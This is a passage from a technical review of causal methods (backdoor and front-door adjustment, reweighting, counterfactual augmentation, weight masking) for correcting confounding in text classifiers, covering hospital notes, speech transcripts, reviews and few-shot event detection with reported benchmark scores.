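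The second experiment replaced location with the reviewer's gender. Adjusting for the type of business again helped, by up to 20%. But the adjusted model did slightly worse than plain regression when the correlation between gender and sentiment shifted, which is when adjustment should help.

Most of this can be explained by the fact that the bias depends on the product of two associations. Resampling had linked gender strongly to the label, but gender was only weakly linked to the words. A classifier predicting gender from the Yelp reviews reached an F1 of only .64, compared with .78 for Twitter users in the 2017 study. Restaurant reviews read much the same whoever writes them. Because the link between gender and the words was close to zero, there was hardly any bias to remove, and plain regression, which scored .95 without a shift, could use many reliable sentiment words. However, the gender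 features still correlated with the label in the training data, and Landeiro and Culotta suspect that the model overfitted to them.

They call this over-adjustment, a term that means something else in epidemiology. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, define overadjustment bias as an increase in the bias of an estimated causal effect caused by adjusting for a variable. It usually arises when the variable is something other than a confounder, such as a mediator, which lies on the path from cause to effect. In their simulation, higher education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but adjusting for smoking, which education reduces, changed the estimate to 13 points. The error is in the causal graph, so more data would not fix it. On Yelp there is no causal effect to estimate, and an unnecessary feature slightly reduces accuracy.

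Landeiro and Culotta propose two safeguards. The first is to use domain knowledge to adjust only for attributes that clearly affect how people write. The second, which they left for future work, is to measure how well the text predicts each attribute and set v accordingly. Gender would then get a weak adjustment on Yelp and a strong one on Twitter.

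## Hospital notes: confounding by institution and by author

Yelp reviews contained few signs of the reviewer's gender, but clinical notes usually contain more signs of the hospital where they were written, because each hospital has its own abbreviations, set phrases and documentation habits. Annotated notes are scarce, so researchers often pool notes from several hospitals. If a condition's base rate (the share of notes with the positive label) is higher at one hospital, a classifier can use that hospital's style to predict the label. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this confounding by provenance.

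Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, split the mechanism into two parts. Let s be the features of a note that are related to the label y only through the hospital z. Then

$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P(z \mid s)$$

where $P(z \mid s)$ measures how well the style identifies the hospital, and $P(y \mid z)$ is the hospital's base rate. Suppose that 41% of the notes from one hospital mention drug abuse and 20% of those from another, and that a certain abbreviation makes it 90% likely that a note comes from the first. The abbreviation then implies a probability of 0.9 × 41% + 0.1 × 20%, or 39%. An abbreviation typical of the second hospital implies 22%. Neither has anything to do with drugs. If the two base rates later swap, each abbreviation pushes the prediction in the wrong direction.

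### Drug abuse in notes from two sources

Ding and colleagues tested backdoor adjustment on the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), which contains 4,405 passages about patients' substance use, work and living situation. Of these, 2,528 come from the notes of chronic pain patients at the University of Washington (UW) and 1,877 from the discharge notes of intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The task is to detect current or past drug abuse, which annotators found in 41.1% of the UW passages and 19.8% of the MIMIC passages. Ding and colleagues think the gap comes from how SHAC's makers sampled each source rather than from how common drug abuse was there. The makers had used an active-learning algorithm to pick 71% of the original training passages, in order to find more cases of substance use, unemployment and homelessness.

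To create shifts, they drew 2,000 passages for training and 500 for testing. The training set always had a positive rate of 50% for UW and 20% for MIMIC. In the test set they varied the ratio

$$\alpha = \frac{P(y=1 \mid \text{MIMIC})}{P(y=1 \mid \text{UW})}$$

which was 0.4 in training, while keeping the overall positive rate and the mix of sources the same as in training. If half the passages come from each source, for example, α = 2.5 means that the two rates have swapped, to 20% for UW and 50% for MIMIC. The corpus had enough passages for 1,287 such settings, and they ran each one five times.

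They represented each passage in two ways, by which words it contains and by its Sentence-BERT embedding. Sentence-BERT is a pretrained language model, and its embedding is a list of numbers, here 384, that reflect the passage's meaning. With each representation, they compared plain logistic regression with Landeiro and Culotta's adjusted version, at the same strength of v = 10.

The score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged passages that are positive, and recall is the share of positive passages that the classifier flags. The area summarises both over all thresholds, and 1 is a perfect score. AUPRC depends only on how the classifier ranks the passages, and the averaging step doesn't change that ranking, so any difference between the two regressions must come from including the hospital during training.

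When the positive passages moved towards MIMIC, the adjusted model did better than plain regression. At the largest shifts, it was ahead by 0.02 to 0.04 with word features and by 0.04 to 0.06 with Sentence-BERT. When the positive passages moved further towards UW, it did worse by 0.01 to 0.02 with either kind of feature.

The adjustment improved scores more with Sentence-BERT than with word features, but that doesn't make Sentence-BERT the more robust choice. With half the passages from each source, the adjusted model scored 0.87 to 0.93 with Sentence-BERT and 0.90 to 0.94 with word features. Sentence-BERT gave the best score when the test data resembled the training data, but it lost more under a shift, so the adjustment had more to recover.

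### When the direction of the shift is unknown

The asymmetry follows from the training data, in which UW passages were positive two and a half times as often as MIMIC passages. Plain regression therefore uses UW style as a predictor of drug abuse. If UW's share of the positives grows, that predictor becomes more reliable, and ignoring it loses useful information. If more of the positives come from MIMIC instead, UW style becomes less predictive and eventually misleading. Whether to ignore hospital style therefore depends on whether the correlation in the training data is likely to strengthen or weaken, whichever hospital is involved.

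A second study supports this reading. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, also trained classifiers on data in which the MIMIC passages were positive three times as often as the UW ones. Scores then mostly rose as more of the positives came from MIMIC, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

Someone who can't tell which way the shift will go can still compare the possible gain and loss. With Sentence-BERT, the midpoints of the reported ranges are a gain of 0.05 if the correlation weakens and a loss of 0.015 if the shift goes the other way. Adjustment therefore raises the expected score if the chance that the correlation weakens is above 0.015/0.065, or 23%. With word features, the threshold is 33%. These thresholds are somewhat too low, because they use gains from the far end of the range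 of shifts, and a small shift brings a smaller gain or none. Still, a user who mainly wants to avoid a bad outcome should adjust, since the possible loss is small.

It is sometimes possible to predict whether the correlation between site and label will weaken or strengthen after training. Tan and colleagues describe a site that selects notes likely to mention substance abuse for the training data, then runs the classifier on its ordinary notes. The site's share of positive notes falls, and so does the correlation between site and label. This is probably common, because dataset makers often search for rare cases at some sites more than at others. The correlation can also strengthen, for example if the hospital with the higher rate opens an addiction clinic.

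### Larger language models

In their second study, Ding and colleagues asked whether embeddings from a larger model make adjustment unnecessary. They fed embeddings from three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to the same two kinds of regression. As a second dataset, they combined about 10,700 sentences from a white supremacist forum with about 41,000 texts that annotators had written to train hate-speech detectors. To measure robustness, they fitted a line to the AUPRC as a function of log α. A slope of zero means the shift makes no difference. The table gives the slopes for training data with α = 0.33 and a medium overall positive rate (48% for SHAC, 44% for hate speech).

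| Text features | SHAC, plain | SHAC, adjusted | Hate speech, plain | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word presence | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

Without adjustment, Llama 2 was hardly more robust than a list of words, and the largest version was no better than the smallest. Adjustment made nearly all the slopes on SHAC close to flat, but on hate speech it removed only about half of the slope for Llama 2. One explanation is that a word feature such as a hospital's abbreviation can lose its weight without affecting anything else, whereas each number in an embedding mixes style with content. Ding and colleagues also used the same adjustment strength (v = 10) for every model,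 which may have been wrong for some, since the embeddings ranged from 384 to 8,192 numbers. A flat slope does not imply a high score, as the word features had the flattest slope on hate speech after adjustment but scored well below the embeddings.

These experiments left the language models unchanged. Tan and colleagues instead fine-tuned BERT, so that training could alter the whole network, and compared 18 training methods. The positive rate in the training data was about 80% in one source and 20% in the other, and the test data reversed these rates. The scores below are worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. They cover SHAC, the hate-speech data and a task of predicting death in hospital from MIMIC-III notes, where the "source" is whether the patient came through the emergency room.

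| Training method | SHAC | Death in hospital | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83 | 37 | 51 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 |
| LISA | 87 | 42 | 56 |

Downsampling is the same subsampling that matched the strong adjustment on Twitter. Upsampling repeats examples from the rare combinations of source and label. LISA trains on blends of two texts, such as two notes with the same label from different sources. The other 14 methods, most of them more elaborate, averaged between 56% and 60% over the three tasks, compared with 57% for plain training. Downsampling averaged 65%, even though it keeps only 40% of the training data at these rates. But on the mortality task, even the best methods got fewer than half of the worst group right, which is worse than chance.

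Tan and colleagues left backdoor adjustment out of the main comparison because its inventors did not design it for fine-tuned networks. In a side test on SHAC, its worst-group accuracy was 52%, compared with 83% for plain training. It was also worse on online comments (38% against 51%), about level on hate speech and MultiNLI, and better on a second mortality task with the patient's sex as the confounder (39% against 28%). Tan and colleagues used default settings for backdoor adjustment but tuned plain training. This difference explains little of the gap on SHAC, where untuned plain training scored 85%.

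A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning removes what made the method work. In the regression, an L2 penalty favoured the added features over the words, but BERT's default settings include no such penalty. The network can also change its representation of the text during training, so it can encode the hospital's style even when it receives the hospital as a separate input.

In the experiments, accuracy fell almost linearly with log α, and a straight line accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation on the three tasks. A hospital could therefore measure the line in advance and estimate current accuracy from the current α, if it labels enough new notes to know α. A model's worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not predict its accuracy after a shift. Tan and colleagues trained with the correlation in only one direction but advise testing both, citing *Tailoring task arithmetic to address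 bias in models trained on multi-institutional datasets* (2025), which found that performance can depend on the direction.

### Speech transcripts and weight masking

In dementia detection, the text is a transcript of speech, and the speaker's gender can be a confounder. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (Sheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections. In one, 290 people describe a picture of a kitchen scene from a standard language test. The other contains 394 interviews about health and daily life.

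Their simplest method, the Dual Filter, tries to remove the confounder from a network after fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune one copy of BERT to detect dementia and another copy, from the same starting point, to detect gender. The gender copy trains only on healthy speakers, so that it doesn't pick up signs of dementia.
2. In each copy, find the weights that changed most.
3. In the dementia model, set to zero the weights that changed a lot in both copies. A variant zeroes those that changed a lot only in the gender copy.

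In one setting on the picture descriptions, dementia was five times as common among men as among women in the training data, and the ratio was reversed in the test data. The false-positive rate here is the probability of dementia that the model assigns to healthy speakers. Zeroing 10% of the weights cut the difference in this rate between men and women from 0.23 to 0.03, while AUPRC fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

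This result is hard to generalise from. Each experiment used 750 transcripts for training, validation and testing, so with 290 people many transcripts had to appear more than once. The result also depends on zeroing 10% of the weights, and the right share could differ in a new dataset. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, the Dual Filter averaged 58% in worst-group accuracy, one percentage point more than plain training. The two studies measure different things, since a model can treat two groups more equally without becoming more accurate for the worse-off group. But nothing in the comparison suggests that masking weights solves confounding by provenance.

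### What another caregiver would have written

A similar problem arises within a single hospital. Patients with certain conditions go to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can become a trigger cue for a diagnosis. A hospital may employ thousands of caregivers, many of whom may never have written about a given condition, so it is hard to balance the data by discarding notes.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, instead estimate the note that each of the other caregivers would have written about the same patient. If they could do this perfectly for all K caregivers, every patient would appear K times, once in each style and always with the same label. The style would then carry no information about the diagnosis, so using it would not lower a classifier's average loss on this larger set.

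To estimate the missing notes, they borrow difference-in-differences from economics. An economist who wants to know how a minimum wage affects jobs can compare the change in employment in a state that raised it with the change in a similar state that did not. Comparing changes cancels out any fixed differences between the states. For discharge summaries, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take patient i, for whom the same caregiver wrote the last progress note and the discharge summary.
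2. Find a patient j with the same label, similar medications and laboratory results, and the same caregiver at the progress-note stage, but whose discharge summary is by caregiver c.
3. Convert the notes to embeddings, and subtract j's progress note from j's discharge summary.
4. Add this difference to patient i's progress note.

In symbols, with "pre" for the earlier note,

$$\hat{x}_i(c) = x_{i,\text{pre}} + \big(x_j - x_{j,\text{pre}}\big)$$

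Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, j's progress note is at (2, 1), and the summary by caregiver c is at (2, 4). The difference is (0, 3). If i's progress note is at (3, 1), adding the difference puts the estimated summary in c's style at (3, 4). The classifier can train on this embedding, but people can't read it as text. Feder and colleagues also have a version that prompts a language model to rewrite the text itself, using matched notes as examples of the style.

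The method depends heavily on the matching. The difference between j's two notes reflects the new caregiver, the change from a progress note to a summary, and whatever happened to j in between. It is valid for patient i only if all of this would have been the same for i. Suppose caregiver c mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. Without matching on vital signs, the method could treat blood pressure readings as part of c's style and add them to the notes of healthy patients. Feder and colleagues also assume that every type of patient has some chance of seeing every caregiver. This assumption often fails in a hospital with specialists, most clearly where style and diagnosis are most closely linked.

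### Why not reweight the notes?

Reweighting needs none of these assumptions. It gives each note the weight

$$w_i = \frac{P(y_i)\,P(c_i)}{P(y_i, c_i)}$$

so that rare combinations of diagnosis and caregiver count for more, and the weighted data show no correlation between the two. With unlimited data this leads to the right classifier. The objection of Feder and colleagues concerns limited data.

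If two diagnoses are equally common, and two caregivers are too, but each caregiver sees a different diagnosis 90% of the time, the common combinations get a weight of 0.56 and the rare ones a weight of 5. In a sample of 100 notes, about ten rare notes then carry half the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which ten are sampled. If a combination never occurs, reweighting cannot correct for its absence.

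Feder and colleagues express this with upper bounds on the error in a population where caregiver and diagnosis are unrelated. For each method, the bound is the error on the (weighted or augmented) training data plus a margin. With N notes and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the main parts of the margins are

$$\text{reweighting: } \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{augmentation: } \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \Delta$$

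Here $d_2$ grows with the dependence between diagnosis and caregiver, and Δ is the average distance between the estimated notes and the notes the caregivers would have written. The margin for augmentation doesn't grow with the correlation, but Δ doesn't shrink as N grows. Augmentation should therefore outperform reweighting when data are scarce and the correlation is strong, and reweighting should catch up as data accumulate.

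This happened in their simulation, which had eight artificial "caregivers". They deliberately made the counterfactuals worse by moving each example only part of the way to its new style. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, moving them about 20% of the way was enough to beat reweighting. With a larger training set, reweighting overtook this poor version of augmentation. The best accuracy in that experiment was 85%, from augmentation that moved examples 30% of the way, while a classifier that saw only the genuine features reached 93%.

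### Tests on notes from other hospitals

The experiments by Ding, Tan and their colleagues use only sources that also appear in the training data. A hospital absent from training poses a further problem for backdoor adjustment, because the sum over z has no term for it. Giving less weight to known hospitals' habits may still help, but the new hospital will have its own habits.

The loss from such a move can be large. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* covers 13 clinical datasets, including discharge summaries, X-rays and heart recordings. The usual practice of testing on data from the same source overestimated accuracy on external datasets by 20% on average, which the paper attributes to shortcuts in how clinicians collect data. For instance, doctors may use a special scanning protocol for patients they already suspect of having a lung disease, and a model can learn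 to recognise the protocol.

Feder and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III and tested them on notes from elsewhere. One task was to find clues to a patient's identity that remained after names, dates and other known identifiers were removed. The outside data, i2b2-2006, are discharge summaries from the Partners HealthCare hospital group. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over five runs. All the methods start from PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical abstracts.

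| Method | MIMIC-III | i2b2-2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Naive augmentation | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 79.7 | 71.9 |

Naive augmentation adds examples generated by a language model without any matching. It had the best score on MIMIC-III and the worst on the outside data, so the benefit of counterfactuals can't come just from more training examples. Counterfactual augmentation recovered about 40% of the performance that plain training lost between MIMIC-III and the outside data. It beat reweighting by only 1.9 points, and it is hard to tell how reliable that lead is without the spread across runs.

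The gains were larger on the other two tasks. When identifying medical conditions in i2b2-2010, counterfactual augmentation raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 compared with plain training. It also did best at dividing notes from a private dataset into sections. Reweighting and three other methods designed for such shifts also helped on both tasks, but less. On restaurant reviews with an artificial link between the rating and any mention of food, the version of counterfactual augmentation that rewrites text scored 75%, compared with 68% for reweighting and 64% for plain training.

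In the hospital tests, patients, note formats and documentation habits changed along with the caregivers, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement comes from ignoring individual style.

Rewriting a note can remove facts that its label depends on, a risk that the scores don't measure. Real patient notes are confidential, so Feder and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented discharge summary for a man with pneumonia, which GPT-4 rewrote in the style of a terser doctor. The original describes him as 58 years old with a history of hypertension, but the rewritten version calls him "a middle-aged man" and leaves out the hypertension. If the task were to detect hypertension, this pair would train the classifier to find it in a note that no longer mentions it.

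## Event detection: averaging over possible trigger words

A classifier loses little by ignoring a hospital's abbreviations, because they carry no information about a diagnosis. Event detection is harder because the word that misleads a classifier is usually also its best evidence. The task is to find the words in a text that express events and give each one an event type. In a report of people killed by hostile fire in Iraq, the event trigger is "fire" and the type is Attack. In a sentence about a company that plans to fire its manager, the same word expresses the end of a job. A detector that labels every "fire" as an Attack is using the event trigger as a trigger cue.

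Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Honey or Poison?*, try to weaken the influence of trigger words without removing them. They treat the event trigger as a confounder and apply backdoor adjustment, which means averaging over other words that could have taken its place.

### Learning an event type from five sentences

Labelling events by hand is expensive, and users keep needing new event types. In few-shot event detection, a model therefore has to learn a new type from a handful of labelled sentences (the support set) and recognise it in other sentences (the queries). In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, each support set contains five examples of one event type with the triggers marked, and the model has to find every trigger of that type in the queries.

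One common approach is the prototypical network. An encoder, here BERT, turns each word into a vector that reflects both the word and its context. The network averages the vectors of the marked triggers to get a prototype of the event type, and averages the vectors of all the other words to get a prototype of "no event":

$$\mathbf{p}_k = \frac{1}{|R_k|}\sum_{\mathbf{r}\in R_k}\mathbf{r}$$

where $R_1$ contains the trigger vectors and $R_0$ the rest. It then labels each word in a query according to which prototype is closer. A relation network also compares words with prototypes, but it replaces the fixed distance with a small neural network that learns how to compare them.

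The encoder learns from other event types that have plenty of labelled examples. Training repeatedly draws a small support set and some queries for one of these types, which imitates the conditions at test time. For a new type, the model only has to compute new prototypes.

### The trigger curse

ACE05, a widely used corpus of news, blogs and broadcasts, has 33 event types. Chen and colleagues found that the five most frequent triggers of each type account for 78% of event occurrences. For Attack, the most frequent triggers are "war", "attack", "fight", "fire" and "bomb". A program that stored five words per type could find over three quarters of the events without using the rest of the sentence, although it would raise false alarms whenever one of the words meant something else. A model trained on only five examples, which may share a trigger, is even less likely to learn from the context.

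Annotators' habits may strengthen the pattern. *MsPrompt* (2023) reports that nearly every event in ACE05 with the trigger "war" is labelled Attack, and attributes this to "annotation inertia", the tendency to give a familiar word its usual label. If annotators labelled the test data the same way, word matching also improves test scores.

Hiding the trigger from the model usually makes detection worse. Chen and colleagues tested an encoder from earlier research that uses adversarial training to suppress the trigger's identity. It lowered the F1 score of a prototypical network from 67.3 to 53.9 on ACE05 and from 44.5 to 21.8 on MAVEN, a larger corpus of Wikipedia texts. The trigger curse is the dilemma that relying too much on the trigger makes a model generalise badly, while relying on it too little makes the model miss events.

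### A causal graph of a labelled sentence

Chen and colleagues use a causal graph to describe how a support sentence is produced. Its six variables are the event E, the trigger T, the context C, the finished sentence S, the query Q and the result Y, which records whether the query matches the support sentence.

- E → T: the writer picks a word for the event.
- E → C ← T: the event and the chosen word both shape the rest of the sentence. "Fire" calls for a different construction than "bombed".
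- C → S ← T: context and trigger together form the sentence.
- S → Y ← Q: the result depends on the sentence and the query.

The context influences the result through the sentence. But there is also a backdoor path from C back to T and on through S to Y, so the trigger is a common cause of the context and the result. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary training therefore credits the context with what is really the effect of the trigger. They want the effect of the context alone:

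$$P(Y \mid do(C), e, q) = \sum_{t}\sum_{s} P(Y \mid s, q)\,P(s \mid C, t)\,P(t \mid e)$$

The derivation splits the left side over all possible triggers t and sentences s, then simplifies three factors:

1. Given the sentence and the query, nothing else in the graph affects the match. The first factor is therefore P(Y | s, q), which is what the few-shot model computes.
2. With the trigger fixed, no open backdoor path links the context to the sentence. Setting the context from outside thus has the same effect on the sentence as observing it, which gives P(s | C, t). In practice, this factor puts the trigger t into each of the available contexts and weights them equally.
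3. Setting the context from outside does not change how writers choose a trigger. The last factor is therefore P(t | e), the probability of the word t given the event.

Without the intervention, the last factor would be P(t | C, e), the probability of the trigger given the context as well. As in the general backdoor formula, the adjustment only changes the weights.

### Substitute words and their weights

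Nobody records P(t | e), since a support sentence contains only the trigger its writer chose. Chen and colleagues estimate it with a masked language model, a model that has learned to fill in hidden words. They mask the trigger, take the words the model proposes, and keep the original trigger as an additional candidate. With $t_0$ as the original and $l_i$ as the model's score for candidate $t_i$, the weights are

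$$P(t_0 \mid e) = \lambda, \qquad P(t_i \mid e) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

They set λ to 0.5, so the original word keeps half the weight. Suppose the model generates three substitutes for "fire", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and halving these gives the substitutes' final weights.

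| Candidate | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "fire" (original) | – | 0.5 |
| First substitute | 2 | 0.333 |
| Second substitute | 1 | 0.122 |
| Third substitute | 0 | 0.045 |

The encoder processes the sentence once with each candidate, and the weighted average of the four trigger vectors replaces the original vector in the prototype. For example, suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the word is "fire" and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the context is violent and 0 otherwise. The original trigger's vector is (1, 1) and all three substitutes have the vector (0, 1), so the weighted average is (0.5, 1).

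The query word "fire" in a sentence about a dismissal is at (1, 0), and "shelling" in a sentence about a war is at (0, 1). Both have a squared distance of 1 from the original vector, so an unadjusted network rates them as equally good matches. The squared distance from the averaged vector is 1.25 for "fire" and 0.25 for "shelling". Chen and colleagues apply the adjustment during training, which should make the encoder rely more on context and less on the identity of the word.

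### Scores on new event types

They tested the method on the ACE05, MAVEN and KBP17 corpora. For each corpus, they trained on the more frequent event types and tested on the rarer ones. On MAVEN, for example, they used 120 types for training and 45 for testing. A prediction counts as correct only if both the position and the type of the trigger are right. The table gives micro-F1, which pools events of all types, as a percentage averaged over five training runs.

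| Model | ACE05 | MAVEN | KBP17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the support set | 58.2 | 31.6 | 62.7 |
| Prototypical network, plain | 67.3 | 44.5 | 67.3 |
| Prototypical network, word identity suppressed | 53.9 | 21.8 | 61.4 |
| Prototypical network, adjusted | 76.9 | 55.0 | 73.2 |
| Relation network, plain | 68.7 | 56.0 | 71.2 |
| Relation network, word identity suppressed | 60.1 | 45.9 | 65.4 |
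| Relation network, adjusted | 71.8 | 57.0 | 72.0 |

On average, adjustment raised the score by 8.7 points for prototypical networks and by 1.6 points for relation networks. The gains for prototypical networks are well above the variation between training runs, but the gain for relation networks on each corpus is smaller than the plain network's standard deviation. On KBP17, the macro-F1 of relation networks, which weights every event type equally, fell slightly from 67.2 to 66.4.

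On MAVEN, switching from a plain prototypical network to a plain relation network adds 11.5 points, slightly more than adjusting the prototypical network does. Adjusting the relation network adds only 1 point, so the adjustment and the learned comparison seem to correct much the same weakness. A possible explanation is that a fixed distance gives the word's identity too much influence, which a learned comparison can reduce without the adjustment.

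Chen and colleagues also used ACE05 to test directly how models handle ambiguous words. They started with the usual benchmark design, which draws a small set of queries for each support set. All the models scored higher on this design than in the main experiment, because recognising frequent triggers is enough to do well. The researchers then added queries that contain a trigger word from the support set but no event of that type. Every model's score dropped, but the adjusted prototypical network still did well.

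One example gives the most direct evidence that the method reduces word matching. The support sentence is about getting a politician to "run" again, which is a Nominate event, and the query is about releasing a terrorist to "run" the PLO. The plain network marked the second "run" as a nomination, but the adjusted network did not.

### Adjusting the support set, the query or both

In the formula, the intervention applies to the context of the support sentences, but the same averaging can also be applied to the queries. Chen and colleagues tried it on the support sentences alone, on the queries alone, and on both, using their development data. The scores are again micro-F1.

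| Network | Adjustment | ACE05 | MAVEN | KBP17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical | None | 63.8 | 44.0 | 68.0 |
| Prototypical | Support set | 76.3 | 55.1 | 74.8 |
| Prototypical | Query | 65.8 | 37.9 | 69.3 |
| Prototypical | Both | 74.0 | 51.2 | 74.9 |
| Relation | None | 66.9 | 55.6 | 71.1 |
| Relation | Support set | 68.4 | 54.3 | 69.1 |
| Relation | Query | 66.3 | 57.9 | 71.6 |
| Relation | Both | 69.3 | 56.9 | 72.7 |

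On MAVEN, the prototypical network scored 44.0 without any adjustment, 55.1 with the support set adjusted, and 37.9 with only the queries adjusted. For relation networks, adjusting only the support set, as the formula prescribes, lowered the score on two of the three corpora. On MAVEN they did best with only the queries adjusted, and the graph does not explain why this helped them but hurt the prototypical network.

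Chen and colleagues used development data to pick the best version for each network and corpus, then reported that version's test scores. The development data closely matched the test data. They used 20 of ACE05's 33 event types for training, 10 for development and 10 for testing, so at least 7 of the test types must also have been development types. By the same arithmetic, at least 42 of the 45 test types in MAVEN, which has 168 types in total, were also development types. Someone with five examples of a new event type has no such data for choosing a version, and the wrong version can lower the score by more than the adjustment raises it.

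### Is the trigger a confounder?

Unlike gender and hospital, the confounders in the earlier cases, an event trigger is part of the evidence for the label, because it is by definition the word that expresses the event. In the causal graph, the trigger is a common cause of the context and the result, so the formula isolates the effect of the context. But a detector needs the evidence of both the word and the context, as the poor results of suppressing the word confirm. Leaving half the weight on the original word is a compromise between isolating the context's effect and using both kinds of evidence. Chen and colleagues introduce λ to limit noise from the language model, and the causal derivation does not determine its value.

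The arrow from trigger to context is also open to dispute. Chen and colleagues justify it by observing that triggers shape contexts more than the reverse, and by citing case grammar, a linguistic theory in which a sentence is built around its predicate. But a writer may also choose a word to suit the sentence so far. If the arrow runs from context to trigger, the trigger is a mediator, and averaging over it removes part of the context's real effect.

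The formula also requires the weights P(t | e), which do not depend on the context, but a masked language model predicts a word from its context. Its estimate is therefore closer to P(t | C, e), the unadjusted weight that the intervention was supposed to replace. Chen and colleagues argue that the context can stand in for the event because it contains the event's participants. This is a reasonable approximation, but it brings back some of the dependence on context that the derivation removed.

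A second approximation concerns the loss that the model minimises in training. The formula calls for a comparison of the query with every version of every support sentence, followed by an average of the results. To save time, Chen and colleagues average the vectors first and compare the query with the average. Their proof that the two are equivalent assumes that

$$\Big|\sum_s p_s \mathbf{r}_s - \mathbf{q}\Big| \approx \sum_s p_s\,|\mathbf{r}_s - \mathbf{q}|$$

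where $\mathbf{r}_s$ is the vector of support example s, $p_s$ its weight and $\mathbf{q}$ the vector of the query. This holds if the support vectors lie close together compared with their distance from the query. With two equally weighted support vectors at 1 and 3 on a line and a query at 2, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. Substitute words are there to make the support set more varied, which pulls the vectors apart and makes the assumption less plausible. The averaged version can still work well, but the proof doesn't explain why.

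For a prototypical network, the result is hard to distinguish from data augmentation. The network already averages its support examples, so the adjusted prototype is the ordinary prototype of a larger support set, in which each sentence also appears with substitute triggers at lower weights. The causal argument justifies adding these sentences and determines their weights. Adding the same sentences with equal weights would test whether the weighting matters, but Chen and colleagues don't include this baseline.

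Substitution can also fail in practice because a masked language model predicts words that fit the sentence, whether or not they express the event. After "killed by hostile", the word "forces" fits as well as "fire", but it refers to the attackers, not the attack. Multi-word triggers are another problem for a model that predicts one token at a time. According to *DiCoRe* (2025), they make up 2.8% of triggers in ACE and 8% in MAVEN, but 54.6% in CASIE, another event corpus.

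Finally, the event types were new at test time, but the test sentences came from the same corpus as the training sentences. They shared a genre and annotation rules, including any habit of giving a word its usual label. Moving between corpora can be difficult even with plenty of data. *MAVEN* (2020), the paper that introduced the corpus, reports that adding 18,729 MAVEN examples to the training data of an ACE05 detector, with the event types matched by hand, made its performance on ACE05 worse. Training on MAVEN first and then fine-tuning on ACE05 did help. Chen and colleagues do not report testing a model on a different corpus from the one it was trained on.

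### Swapping names instead of triggers

Named entity recognition is the task of finding names in a text and classifying them, for instance as people or places. Yang, Liu and Ouyang (2023), in *Causal Interventions-based Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition*, apply similar reasoning to this task but reverse the roles, so that the entity is the evidence and the context is the possible trigger cue. If the only example of an animal is a sentence about pigeons in a square, a model may associate "square" with animals. The researchers regard the biased selection of a few examples as the confounder.

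They call their method backdoor adjustment, but this confounder has no recorded values to average over, and their formula is the front-door formula. It estimates the effect of the context t on the label y through an intermediate variable, the entity e:

$$P(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_e P(e \mid t)\sum_{t'} P(y \mid e, t')\,P(t')$$

The inner sum combines an entity with every context t′. To imitate it, Yang and colleagues replace the entities in each training sentence with others of the same type. With only one example per type, there may be no other entity to swap in, so they instead combine the current prototype with one saved from earlier rounds of training. The full method also separates entities from other words and reweights the examples.

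The swaps weaken the link between a particular entity and its context, but they do not clearly break the link between the context and the entity's type, which is the one the argument is about. If dogs replace the pigeons in the square, "square" still occurs only with animals. The swaps also give the model more varied examples of each type, which may help for reasons unrelated to confounding.

The reported gains are nonetheless large. Few-NERD, the benchmark, has 66 fine-grained entity types in 8 broad categories. In one version, training and test types can share a broad category. On that version, with five types and five to ten examples of each, the method scored 81.9 F1, compared with 70.9 for the best earlier method. Without the swaps, it scored 61.7.

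In the other version, the test types come from broad categories absent from training. This should be harder, and all six competing methods scored lower on it than on the first version. The new method scored higher, at 86.9, and Yang and colleagues do not explain why. Determining whether the method transfers better to distant types would require an independent replication.

### What later comparisons tested

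In *Few-shot Event Detection*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran 12 methods under the same conditions on ACE05, MAVEN and a third corpus, ERE. This broad, independent comparison doesn't settle whether the causal adjustment works, because they listed the method of Chen and colleagues in their overview but did not rerun it. In their main setting, a model gets a few examples of every event type and no other training data. The table gives micro-F1 with five examples per type.

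| Method | ACE05 | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.5 | 52.1 |
| Prototypical network | 47.2 | 51.7 |
| ChatGPT with examples in the prompt | 34.3 | 22.7 |
| Best combination of existing components | 54.4 | 54.7 |

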